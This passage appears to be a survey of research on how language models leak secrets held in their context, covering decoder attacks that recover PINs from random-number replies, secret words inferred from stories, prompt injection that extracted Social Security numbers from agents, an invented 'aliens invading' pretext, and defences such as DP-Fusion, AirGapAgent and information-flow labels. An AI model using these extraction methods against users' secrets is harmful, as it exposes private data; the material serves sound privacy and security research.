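The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, as their developers offered them in April 2026. The table gives the best result across all prompts and decoders.

| Length of secret | Chance of guessing it | What the decoders recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10% | Every secret from six models, 99% from Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% from GPT-5.4 nano |
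| 2 digits | 1% | Every secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | 0.01% | 82% of secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 digits | 0.000001% | 41% of the individual digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro, where guessing would get 10% |

The attacker can train decoders on every possible two-digit secret. But hardly any of the four-digit test secrets had appeared in training, so the decoders for those must have learned a general pattern.

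The 82% came from an adaptive attack. The attacker asks for 100 random four-digit numbers and decodes the first digit from the reply. If it seems to be 7, the attacker next asks for 100 numbers that begin with 7, and so on through the remaining digits. Fixed prompts recovered only 44% of Opus's four-digit secrets. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive attack recovered only 23%, compared with 44% for fixed prompts.

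GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither exceeded chance with secrets of four digits or more. Their figures for individual digits fit this poorly for Grok 4.1 Fast, because with eight-digit secrets the decoders got the first digit right more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

Lists and tables of numbers leaked the most. Recipes, quizzes and short creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets, even when the prompt asked for plenty of figures. But an assistant can leak a secret without producing random numbers. Fairoze and colleagues also tried 178 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, with a one-digit secret in the context, and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder that used only a numerical summary of each reply's meaning still identified Opus's secret in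 61% of 80 test cases. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only features of the reply's length was right 41% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

At August 2026 prices, collecting enough replies to attack two-digit secrets in Opus costs about $54, and the adaptive attack on four-digit secrets costs about $5,000. The attacker pays this only once, because the same decoder works against everyone who uses the model. Attackers can do more if they can insert instructions into text that an agent reads. Fairoze and colleagues recovered full Social Security numbers this way from agents that had refused every direct request.

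### How avoiding a number gives it away

Suppose a model's two-digit PIN is 42, and someone keeps asking it for a random number from 00 to 99. The model never answers 42 and gives each of the other 99 numbers equally often. A simulator, which has no PIN, gives all 100 numbers equally often.

For a single answer, the total variation distance between the two is only 0.01, since the simulator says 42 one time in a hundred and the model never does. But the observer can wait until every other number has come up:

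| Answers | Other numbers still unseen, on average | Observer's chance of naming the PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 3% |
| 300 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 500 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 99.8% |

After k answers, the distance from the simulator is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, the chance that the simulator would have said 42 by then. It passes 0.5 at 69 answers and is about 0.993 at 500. At first, the distance grows in proportion to the number of answers, which is faster than in the restaurant example, because a single answer of 42 would prove that the PIN is something else.

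A stricter instruction never to say 42 can't fix this, because the model has to say 42 once in a hundred answers, like any other number, to match the simulator. The observer then learns nothing, since 42 comes up just as often when the PIN is 17. A filter that deleted the PIN from every reply would bring the leak back, just as the database auditor's refusal to disclose the largest bonus revealed the amount. Defences avoid this leak if they limit the secret's influence on the answers instead of searching the answers for the secret.

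### Evidence that models avoid their secrets

Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance "suppression" and propose it as the main cause of the leak. They measure it by how often a model gives its secret when it produces numbers of the same length. A suppression of 0 means the secret comes up as often as it would by chance, and 1 means it never comes up.

Across the eight models, suppression and leakage rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. A correlation this strong across eight models is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes mostly from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three leakiest models it fell to 0.50, but three data points are too few to draw a conclusion from. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets more than Claude Opus 4.6 did (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less.

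Another test put several numbers of the same length into the context and told the model to protect only one. The decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models in this test. They never recovered the others more often than chance, so they weren't picking up just any number in the context. Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced its protected number. This is probably the best evidence for suppression, because the protected and unprotected numbers were in the same context.

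The wording of the instruction also mattered. This table shows the percentage of digits that a decoder got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, formal confidentiality policy | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| A strict rule, followed by the secret | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| The standard instruction | 43 | 42 | 70 |
| One line asking the model to keep it private | 5 | 17 | 69 |
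| A PIN in a file of confidential notes | 4 | 8 | 66 |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, firmer instructions made the secret easier to recover. Gemini suppressed its secrets almost completely under every wording, and its leak varied little between them. The low scores may understate the leak, because Fairoze and colleagues trained the decoders only on replies to the standard instruction. A score of 4% or 5% is worse than blind guessing, which suggests that the decoder was misreading the replies, and a decoder trained on the one-line instruction might find more. Still, suppression itself, which can be measured without a decoder, nearly disappeared under the casual wordings.

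Training increased the leak in OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training, but the base version already leaked more than half of the information. An observer who knows nothing about a two-digit number faces 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The decoders had 2.91 bits left after reading replies from the base version, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and 1.37 bits left after all the later stages. Training on example conversations and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers both increased the leak, while training on preferences between replies had no effect.

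The attack also requires the attacker to know the secret's length and the instruction to name a particular value to protect, because a general request for discretion gives the model nothing specific to avoid. When the memory file contained many other numbers, recovery of two-digit secrets fell to 3% for Opus and 1% for GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the secrets were random digits, whereas a password or a sentence about someone's health has no short list of alternatives that the model could be trained to produce equally often.

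### How many questions an attacker needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure a leak by mutual information: the number of bits by which one reply reduces the observer's uncertainty, on average. If the secret has K equally likely values and each reply leaks I bits, an observer who wants to be wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I

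questions. In the PIN example, K is 100 and each answer leaks log₂(100/99), or about 0.0145 bits. To be right 90% of the time, the observer needs at least 343 answers according to the formula, and in fact about 600.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler bound, log₂(1/ε)/I, which can't hold in general. If one reply settles a yes-or-no question with certainty, I is 1 bit and one question is enough, but the formula would require ten questions for an error rate of one in a thousand.

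The longer formula also shows that the account of suppression is incomplete. If a model avoided only its exact four-digit PIN, each random number would leak 0.00014 bits, and an observer would need at least 76,000 of them. The adaptive attack on Opus used four replies of 100 numbers each. The later requests reveal more because they narrow the range, but the decoder has to infer the first digit from 100 unrestricted numbers. Avoiding one PIN that starts with 7 would lower the share of numbers starting with 7 from 10% to 9.99%, which nobody could detect in a list of 100. Yet the decoder recovered 82% of the PINs, so it must have got the first digit right at least that often. Opus must therefore have changed how often it gave a whole class of numbers, perhaps all those that begin like the PIN.

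Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models against attacks that tried to extract hidden instructions, get past refusals and recover unlearned text. When the attacker chose each question in light of earlier replies, doubling the information leaked per question roughly halved the number of questions needed. Attacks with questions fixed in advance showed no such pattern. Attackers needed about a thousand questions when they saw only the text of the reply, about a hundred when they could also see the probability of each word, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. A limit on the number of questions therefore gives less protection when each question leaks more, and a provider who starts showing the model's reasoning should lower the limit.

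### Secret words in stories, and models with public weights

A secret can leak through prose as well as through numbers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. No story contained the word. A second copy of the model then had to say which of two stories, written with different secret words, went with a given word. Llama 4 was right 79% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One story that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with the secret word "violin" describes a stringed instrument of warm amber wood and the bow on the shelf below.

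The story moves towards the secret, which is the opposite of suppression. Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme or image connected with the word. For six of the seven models, the guesser now did much worse than chance. With GPT-5.4 it was right only 9% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made them right 91% of the time. In one attempt to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at ninety miles an hour. The stricter instruction did make the word harder to name outright, with correct guesses falling from 45 to 2 across 210 attempts. The instruction therefore helps against an observer who has no idea what the secret is, but not against one who wants to check a suspicion.

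Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to reproducing the PIN example when it wrote stories. When told to hide its secret word, it usually wrote about a lighthouse keeper, whether the word was "violin", "copper" or "entropy". When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read several of these stories could work out that the word was "lighthouse" because the story didn't have one in it.

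*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studies open models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker with the weights doesn't have to train a decoder. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN into the instructions on their own copy of the model, computes how likely that copy is to produce the observed replies, and picks the PIN that makes those replies most likely. This is the best strategy in the guessing game, using calculated probabilities instead of estimates.

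Bhardwaj and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to keep a four-digit PIN private and asked it for ten random even numbers. From one such list, an attacker could tell which of four PINs was in the context, or that there was none, 77% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Avoiding the PIN itself can't explain much of that result, because three of the four PINs were odd and wouldn't appear in a list of even numbers anyway. With about 20 lists per PIN, the attacker identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly from all 10,000 possibilities, even though the researchers had thrown out every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit.

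Stronger instructions reduced this leak, though they did not reduce the one in Opus and GPT-5.4. A warning that someone would audit the output for leaks lowered detection from 79% to 44%, which is still more than twice chance. The result did not carry over well to other models. In a smaller test with six PINs, the attacker recovered one exactly from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B.

Both studies also found cases with no leak, because the model's answer rarely changed. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for integers from 1 to 10, the model gave nearly the same list every time, and detection fell to chance. When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke, Opus told the same one about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words. A simulator can easily reproduce an answer that never changes. Leaks occur when a model's answers vary in a way that depends on the secret. Larger models seem to leak more.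 Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't leak their words in stories, but with the 70-billion version the guesser succeeded 84% of the time.

*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports a similar leak in models that process images as well as text. Attackers used a weaker model as a stand-in for the target, and their success rate rose with the number of harmless questions they asked, to as high as 80%.

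### Personal memories and the norms of a setting

A PIN should stay hidden from almost everyone, but whether an assistant should share most of what it remembers about its user depends on the recipient. For example, a diagnosis belongs in an email to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. Under contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. Applying the theory requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is shared.

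Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, turned this into a test. They invented ten users with an average of 147 personal facts each, and asked models to write messages for them to banks, doctors, employers and others. For each message, they labelled facts as necessary or inappropriate and left out the debatable ones. A second model then listed the facts the message revealed. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts in messages where they didn't belong. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when GPT-5 wrote each message five times. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of inappropriate disclosure, 14.8% with five messages per task, but it also included only 44% of the necessary facts, so sharing less is not much of a solution.

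A judge that reads the message can find only what the message states or implies. For one of these users, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 memories and trained a decoder to tell from the resulting messages which memories had been in the context. The decoder detected 64% of the memories that were there and wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't, an advantage of 0.319. A judge that only read the messages for explicit repetition had an advantage of 0.058. Part of this gap exists because the judge's false-alarm rate was only 2.4%. At that rate, the decoder found 14% of the memories and the judge 8%.

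One message explains a change in productivity to a performance review committee. It mentions four days of leave for court appearances, and both the judge and the decoder detected that memory. The context also included a memory that the user had read two books about adoption. The message never mentions adoption, but the decoder correctly reported that memory too.

If the comparison model is the same model run without the memory, an advantage of 0.319 means that their outputs differ by at least 0.319 in total variation distance, averaged over the 15 memories. This clearly fails the simulator condition, though for only one user and one model. Researchers disagree about whether it is also a privacy failure. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a memory which measurably shaped an unrelated message has already left its proper setting, even if nobody can read it in that message. Shvartzshnaider and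 Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reject this general approach, though they were writing about earlier work. They argue that contextual integrity does not equate privacy with secrecy. Under that theory, a flow of information is a violation only if it breaks a norm of the setting, so they argue that researchers who count every leak of sensitive data as a violation have misapplied it.

Suppose an assistant knows that its user is recently bereaved, and writes to a colleague in a slightly gentler tone. Few people would mind. Most would mind if the assistant's emails let the user's employer infer a pregnancy, even if the emails never mentioned it. Both messages depend on a memory, so a test for influence alone can't separate them. Someone has to use social norms to list what each recipient may know, and the simulator for that recipient receives what is on the list. For example, a diagnosis would be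 given to the simulator for the user's doctor but not to the one for the landlord. The simulator condition then checks whether anything beyond the list reaches each recipient, by whatever route.

Whoever writes the list of permitted knowledge has to consider what its entries reveal in combination, which is harder than sorting facts one at a time. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 invented histories in which no single conversation reveals anything sensitive. For example, the user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a public directory in a third shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the assistant later wrote an ordinary message that didn't call for this information, it stated the whole connection in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on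 its memory system, and in 23% when it had the full history in its context. If the date, the code and the directory entry are all permitted knowledge, a simulator can also connect them, so the disclosure passes the test.

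## Answering as if from a redacted document

Telling a model to keep a secret leaves the secret in its context, where it can influence every answer. A provider who controls the model can instead run it twice, once on the full context and once with the secret blanked out, and keep the first run's answers close to the second's. The second run is a simulator that works alongside the real model on every word. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for paraphrasing documents that contain names, dates and case numbers.

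### Blending two predictions of the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. DP-Fusion changes these probabilities. A tagger, which may be a program or a human annotator, first marks the private words and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and places. For each token of the answer, the system then does the following:

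1. The model reads the document with all private words blanked out, together with the answer so far. This gives the public distribution, p.
2. For each group i, the model reads a version that restores only that group. This gives a private distribution, pᵢ.
3. The system forms the blend λᵢpᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p, using the largest λᵢ between 0 and 1 that keeps the blend within a set distance of p.
4. It averages the blends for all the groups, draws the next token from the average, and adds it to the answer.

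Each blank contains one placeholder token for each token it replaces, so the simulator has the length of the hidden text, as it did for encrypted messages.

The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2,

D₂(P‖Q) = log Σ P(x)²/Q(x),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is 0 when P and Q are the same, and it grows quickly when P favours tokens that are rare under Q. The system computes it in both directions and keeps the larger value below a limit of 2β, where β is the group's privacy budget. Thareja and colleagues mostly used limits between 0.01 and 0.10.

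Suppose the next word will state the applicant's nationality. The model gives "Danish" a probability of 90% when the nationality is visible and 10% when it is hidden. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the divergence between these distributions is about 2.1, far above the limit. With a limit of 0.01, λ is about 0.04 and the blend gives "Danish" 13%. With a limit of 0.10, λ is 0.12 and "Danish" gets 20%. If there are eight groups and the other seven contain no hint of the nationality, the averaging in step 4 reduces these figures to 10.4% and 11.2%. When the next word doesn't depend on the secret, as with "the", the distributions agree, λ is 1 and blending doesn't change the model's prediction.

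The quality of the output depends heavily on the choice of simulator. An earlier method, DP-Decoding, blends the model's distribution with one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This uniform distribution contains no information about the secret, but also none about the rest of the document or about English. At strong privacy settings, the output is a jumble of writing systems and code fragments. DP-Fusion's simulator is given the whole document except the marked words, so it writes normal sentences.

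### How the bound grows with the answer

The limit applies to each token, and the leaks from successive tokens add up. For an answer of T tokens and a document with m groups, Thareja and colleagues give the differential privacy parameter as

ε = T · log((m − 1)/m + e^(4β)/m) + log(1/δ).

This compares the system's output with and without one group of private words. The last term comes from converting Rényi divergence into ε. With the paper's δ of 0.001, this term is 6.9, so the formula would give ε = 6.9 even for an answer that ignored the secret completely.

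Using the divergence directly avoids the conversion. Let D be the first term of the formula, the total divergence over T tokens. If an attacker has to pick the hidden words from five equally likely candidates, the chance of being right is at most 0.2 + 0.4 · √(e^D − 1). The table applies both calculations to the strictest setting, a limit of 0.01, with eight groups.

| Tokens in the answer | ε | Largest factor by which the secret can change an output's probability, apart from δ | Attacker's best chance with five candidates |
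|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 1,300 | 41% |
| 300 | 7.7 | 2,100 | 63% |
| 900 | 9.2 | 9,700 | no limit |

The guarantee is meaningful for a short answer and disappears at about 640 tokens. Paraphrases in the tests could be up to 900 tokens long. Thareja and colleagues report even larger values of ε, from 16 at the strictest setting to 66 at the loosest, so they probably used a different δ or β from the ones they state. An ε of 16 allows a factor of almost nine million.

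These figures are worst cases, reached only if the secret shifts the distribution of every token as far as the limit allows, but most words of a paraphrase hardly depend on an applicant's name. When Thareja and colleagues measured the actual divergence, the resulting ε stayed below the theoretical value and levelled off as they relaxed the limit.

Two paraphrases of the same document can leak twice as much as one. A hospital can avoid this by paraphrasing each record once and letting its chatbot read only the paraphrase.

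### Tests on human rights judgments

Thareja and colleagues tested the method with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Human annotators had marked eight kinds of private information in the judgments, which made up about 16% of the text. The attacker knew the method and the model's weights, and had the whole document except for one group of private words. The attacker had to pick the missing words out of five candidate sets by calculating which set best explained the paraphrase.

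Perplexity measures how well each method's word probabilities predict the original document. A value of 1 would be perfect prediction, and higher values mean the method has lost more of the text. DP-Prompt, another earlier method, limits the model's scores to a fixed range and then samples with added randomness.

| What the model paraphrases | Perplexity | Attacker right (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|---|
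| The original document | 1.03 | 63% |
| The redacted document | 1.46 | 28% |
| Both, with DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.459 | 26% |
| Both, with DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.426 | 29% |
| The original, with DP-Prompt at a noisy setting | 8.44 | 29% |
| The original, with DP-Decoding, 90% model and 10% uniform | 3.96 | 66% |

DP-Fusion is clearly better than the two earlier methods, but its advantage over plain redaction is small. The looser setting undoes about a twelfth of the increase in perplexity that redaction causes, and a language model judging which paraphrase kept more information chose DP-Fusion's over redaction's only 56% of the time. The differences in attack success are within the margin of error, which is about five percentage points for roughly 300 attacks. The success rate doesn't rise steadily as the limit loosens. It was 25% at a limit of 0.05 and 31% at 0.06.

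The attacker scored 28% even against a paraphrase of the redacted document, eight points better than chance. That paraphrase can't depend on the hidden words, so the extra eight points must come from clues in the remaining text or from the way the candidates were chosen. 28% is therefore the right baseline for a simulator-based definition, and DP-Fusion shows no measurable leak beyond it.

Redaction removes much more from medical case reports, so there is more for blending to recover. In 181 such reports, more than half of the text was private. Thareja and colleagues used a simpler version of DP-Fusion with a single group and scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 by its similarity in meaning to the original. Paraphrases of the redacted reports scored 0.50, and paraphrases of the originals scored 0.84. DP-Fusion scored 0.63 with a limit of 5 and 0.83 with a limit of 10. The attacker was right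 12% of the time with a limit of 5 and 17% with a limit of 10, against 69% for the originals.

These results come with no useful guarantee, although they look excellent. With one group, a limit of 5 adds 10 to ε for every token, and a limit of 10 adds 20. The attack also scored below the 20% expected from blind guessing, so it probably misread the paraphrases, and a better attack might find much more. The tests did not include a trained decoder like the ones that recovered PINs.

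### What redaction leaves in

Any private word that the tagger misses appears in both versions of the document, so the simulator can read it and DP-Fusion places no limit on revealing it. The best of three automatic taggers missed 3.9% of the names in the judgments, and the others missed 14% and 19%. The best tagger did worse on codes, such as case numbers, than on names. When this tagger marked the private words in place of human annotators, the attacker was right 51% of the time against the redacted documents and 38% to 43% against DP-Fusion. Thareja and colleagues count this as an advantage for DP-Fusion, but the guarantee doesn't explain it, because blending can't hide a word that both versions contain.

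The surrounding text can also reveal words that the tagger did mark. One judgment concerns a Danish national's complaint against Denmark. The paraphrase of the redacted version describes the state as unspecified, then mentions that a new offence called "limited company stripping" appeared in Denmark. DP-Fusion's paraphrase at the looser setting leaves out the applicant's name and nationality but mentions the Danish authorities and their Ministry of Justice. Anyone could search the court's public judgments for a Danish case about that offence. The simulator standard permits this because the simulator has the same clues. To prevent it, someone would have to mark the offence as private too, which would leave little information about the case in the paraphrase.

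Secrets that an assistant needs for its work raise a similar problem. If we mark a PIN in the assistant's context as private, the blend keeps the assistant from avoiding that number, because the redacted run's context doesn't contain the PIN. But it also stops the assistant from typing the PIN into a login page. The provider would have to switch the blend off only for the login page.

### InvisibleInk and collections of texts

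An organization may want to release text based on many private documents, such as realistic but invented clinical notes for training software. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) protects each document as a whole, so nobody has to mark the private words.

Their system uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For every token, the model computes one set of public logits, with no private document, and B sets of private logits, each with one private document. The system subtracts the public logits from each private set, clips every difference to between −C and C, averages the differences, and adds the average to the public logits. One document can therefore change a token's logit by at most C/B.

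An earlier method by Amin and colleagues clips the full logits. These mostly contain general knowledge about language, which the public logits contain too, so the method uses privacy budget to hide public knowledge such as grammar. The differences between the private and public logits vary about a tenth as much, so Vinod and colleagues can clip them at C = 1, whereas clipping the full logits needs a C of about 8. Their method, InvisibleInk, therefore needs at most an eighth of the computation to produce text of the same quality and privacy. Amin's method fails to produce coherent text with fewer than 50 to 100 documents at a time, while InvisibleInk can work with four to eight times the computation of ordinary generation.

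The number of documents largely determines the strength of the guarantee. With C = 1, ordinary sampling and a δ of one in a million, a 500-token text based on 8 documents has an ε of about 19. With 32 documents, ε falls to about 4.

Good text also requires leaving out unlikely words, and InvisibleInk does this without using the private documents. It keeps the words with the highest public scores and extends the list slightly to include any that the private documents could have moved into the top group. The list therefore reveals nothing about those documents, just as a database auditor's refusals reveal nothing about the data if the auditor decides them without looking at it.

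The simulator for each document has the other B − 1 documents, so a fact that several documents share can appear in the output, as in differentially private training. InvisibleInk is therefore suitable for patterns across many patients but not for a single court judgment. Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, protect single records in a similar way, by averaging clipped private logits with clipped public ones.

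### Keeping the secret from the component that writes

All these methods let the secret influence the answer a little and then limit the total. The older alternative is to allow no influence at all. Goguen and Meseguer introduced this requirement, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that receives a sequence of actions from several users. Take any sequence and delete every action by users who are not allowed to influence Alice. Whatever Alice does next, the machine must give her the same output as it would have given after the full sequence:

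output(full sequence, a) = output(purged sequence, a), for every action a of Alice's.

The simulator is the same machine running on the purged sequence, and the match must be exact, which makes the condition very strict. For example, if a hospital's doctors may not influence its receptionists, a slot that a doctor books has to stay on the receptionist's list of free appointments.

Real systems need exceptions. Rushby describes a trusted component, the Downgrader, which alone may pass information from a secret level to a less secret one. Another example is a device that encrypts the body of each message but sends the address unencrypted, because the network needs to read it. The extended definition can require all information to go through the approved components, but Rushby notes that what those components may let through is a separate problem.

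Noninterference can't hold inside a language model that has read the secret, because any token in the context may slightly affect every later one, as *GIF* (2026) points out. But it can hold between components if the model that writes the answer receives neither the secret nor anything that depends on it. The answer then doesn't depend on the secret either.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) splits a personal assistant into two models. One, the minimizer, reads the user's whole profile and the task, and picks out the information the task requires. The other talks to the outsider and has only what the minimizer passed on. The minimizer finishes before the outsider says anything, so the outsider can't influence the selection.

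They compared this with an ordinary assistant that holds the full profile and decides what to share. With Google's Gemini Ultra, the ordinary assistant protected 94% of the private information from plain questions. When the outsider invented a new context, for example that aliens were invading and the data would save Earth, protection fell to 45%. The divided assistant protected 97% under the same attack. The remaining 3% were mistakes by the minimizer, which can still misjudge what a restaurant needs to know. Each test consisted of one question and one answer about an invented user.

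### Labels that follow the data

Newer systems let an agent handle secrets but control where the results can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels every piece of data with a list of the people who may read it. Combined data can go only to people on all the lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol. Ordinary software checks these labels before the agent sends anything, so the rule holds even if a message persuades the agent to break it.

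In the basic design, everything the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context. An assistant with a diagnosis in its context couldn't send a colleague a restaurant recommendation, or a list of random numbers, unless the colleague was allowed to know the diagnosis. This would have stopped the leaks through harmless answers, but it would also block many messages that reveal nothing.

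Costa and colleagues lessen this problem by hiding data from the planner, the model that decides which tools to use. If the user says "send my three latest emails to Bob", the planner calls the email tool and receives only a name for the result, such as "emails_0". It passes this name to the messaging tool, which inserts the real text. Because the emails never enter the planner's context, its later actions aren't restricted. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the emails and writes one, which the planner also handles only by name.

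This design, FIDES, stopped every attack in a standard test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in emails or web pages to take over the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies the same confidentiality rule under the name "permitted flow".

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the command line, where nobody can tell in advance which files a program will read. The system watches each command as it runs, collects the labels of the files it opens, and checks every network request against them before sending it. It also holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and it stores labels with the files, so a secret copied today still has its label next week. When a request would break a rule, the user decides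 whether to allow it.

The number of these questions matters because people stop reading them. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Flowsh needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed office task as a permissive sandbox that asks for approval of everything it can't guarantee to be safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

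Labels are still a crude measure of what an answer reveals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to divide a context into labelled parts as an open problem, and suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries. *GIF* makes one such estimate by slightly altering the model's internal representation of a passage and measuring how far the probabilities of the output shift. A system could then allow the restaurant recommendation because it depends only weakly on the diagnosis. It would also have to count how often the colleague asks, because small leaks add up over repeated questions.

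### When the choice depends on the secret

Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. It covers secret data that an agent copies into a message, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose a user tells an assistant to read a test result and book a clinic appointment if it is positive. The booking contains no medical data, but anyone who sees it learns the result. Full noninterference would require the agent to stop using all tools with publicly visible effects once it had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

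They offer a way to limit such leaks. The isolated model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the label records that the answer carries at most one bit. A rule can then let a one-bit answer influence an action that a full sentence may not. The limit protects a secret only if someone also counts the answers. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so an attacker who can get the agent to act visibly on the answers to questions like "is it above 5,000?" can find the PIN with at most 14 questions.

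AirGapAgent's minimizer can leak in the same way, because it reads the secrets before choosing what to pass on. If it includes a field for mobility needs only when the user has some, a restaurant learns something from whether the field is present, even before reading it.

A check on outgoing messages can be worse. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares each proposed answer with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. The person asking can't talk to this model, which makes it harder to manipulate. But they can ask for separate poems about diabetes, epilepsy and asthma. If the check blocks only the poem about epilepsy, it has disclosed the diagnosis, as the database auditor's refusal disclosed the bonuses. The check would also approve a list of random numbers, because the list is unrelated in meaning to a PIN.

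The choice leaks nothing if it depends only on permitted knowledge. A minimizer could select fields using only the task and the field names, then send "none" for any selected field that is empty. An agent could fix its sequence of actions before it opens any confidential file. *SPA* (2026) takes such a plan-first approach for agents that keep working across many requests. But an agent with a fixed plan can't book the clinic appointment only when the result is positive. It could book an appointment for everyone who takes the test, or the user could decide that the clinic may know the result, which the clinic's simulator would then receive too.

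## A model compared with one that never saw a text

Blanking out a secret in the context doesn't help if the model learned the secret in training. The simulator then has to be a comparison model trained without the protected text. Most work on this approach concerns copyright, because American law already makes a similar comparison. A copyright holder who sues must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem can each hold a copyright in it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns the idea of access into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness.

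### The definition

For each protected work C, let safe_C be a comparison model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y|x).

The number k is a limit, in bits, on the maximum KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities. If we add up the inequality over all the outputs in a set E, such as all texts substantially similar to C, we get

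p(E|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(E|x).

Whether a given k protects a passage depends on how unlikely the passage is under the comparison model, which never saw it. If that model emits the passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then k = 20 allows the real model a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰, which is negligible. But k = 95 allows 2⁻⁵, or about 3%, and k = 100 allows the real model to recite the passage every time. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) measured how well a small model trained on openly licensed text predicts passages from copyrighted books. A typical passage came to about 4.6 bits per token, so at that rate a passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would be only about 22 tokens long.

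The condition restricts a model's outputs, whereas differentially private training restricts its weights. A near access-free model could store whole books in its weights as long as it didn't reproduce them. The limit is also one-sided, since the real model may be much less likely than the comparison model to produce a given text.

A user can paste a poem into the prompt and ask the model to print it. The condition allows the model to do so because the comparison model will print the poem too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, which nobody would call a copyright violation by the software.

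### Two models trained on separate halves

Training a new comparison model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues get by with two models:

1. Split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half.
2. Train one model on each half, giving q₁ and q₂.
3. For every possible answer, take the smaller of the two probabilities.
4. Divide these numbers by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.

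The comparison model is q₂ for a work in the first half and q₁ for a work in the second. An answer needs support from both models, and each work was used to train only one of them.

The value of k follows from the distance between the two models. The smaller probabilities add up to Z = 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂ on that prompt. Each answer's new probability is at most its probability under either model divided by Z, so

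k = log₂(1/(1 − d)).

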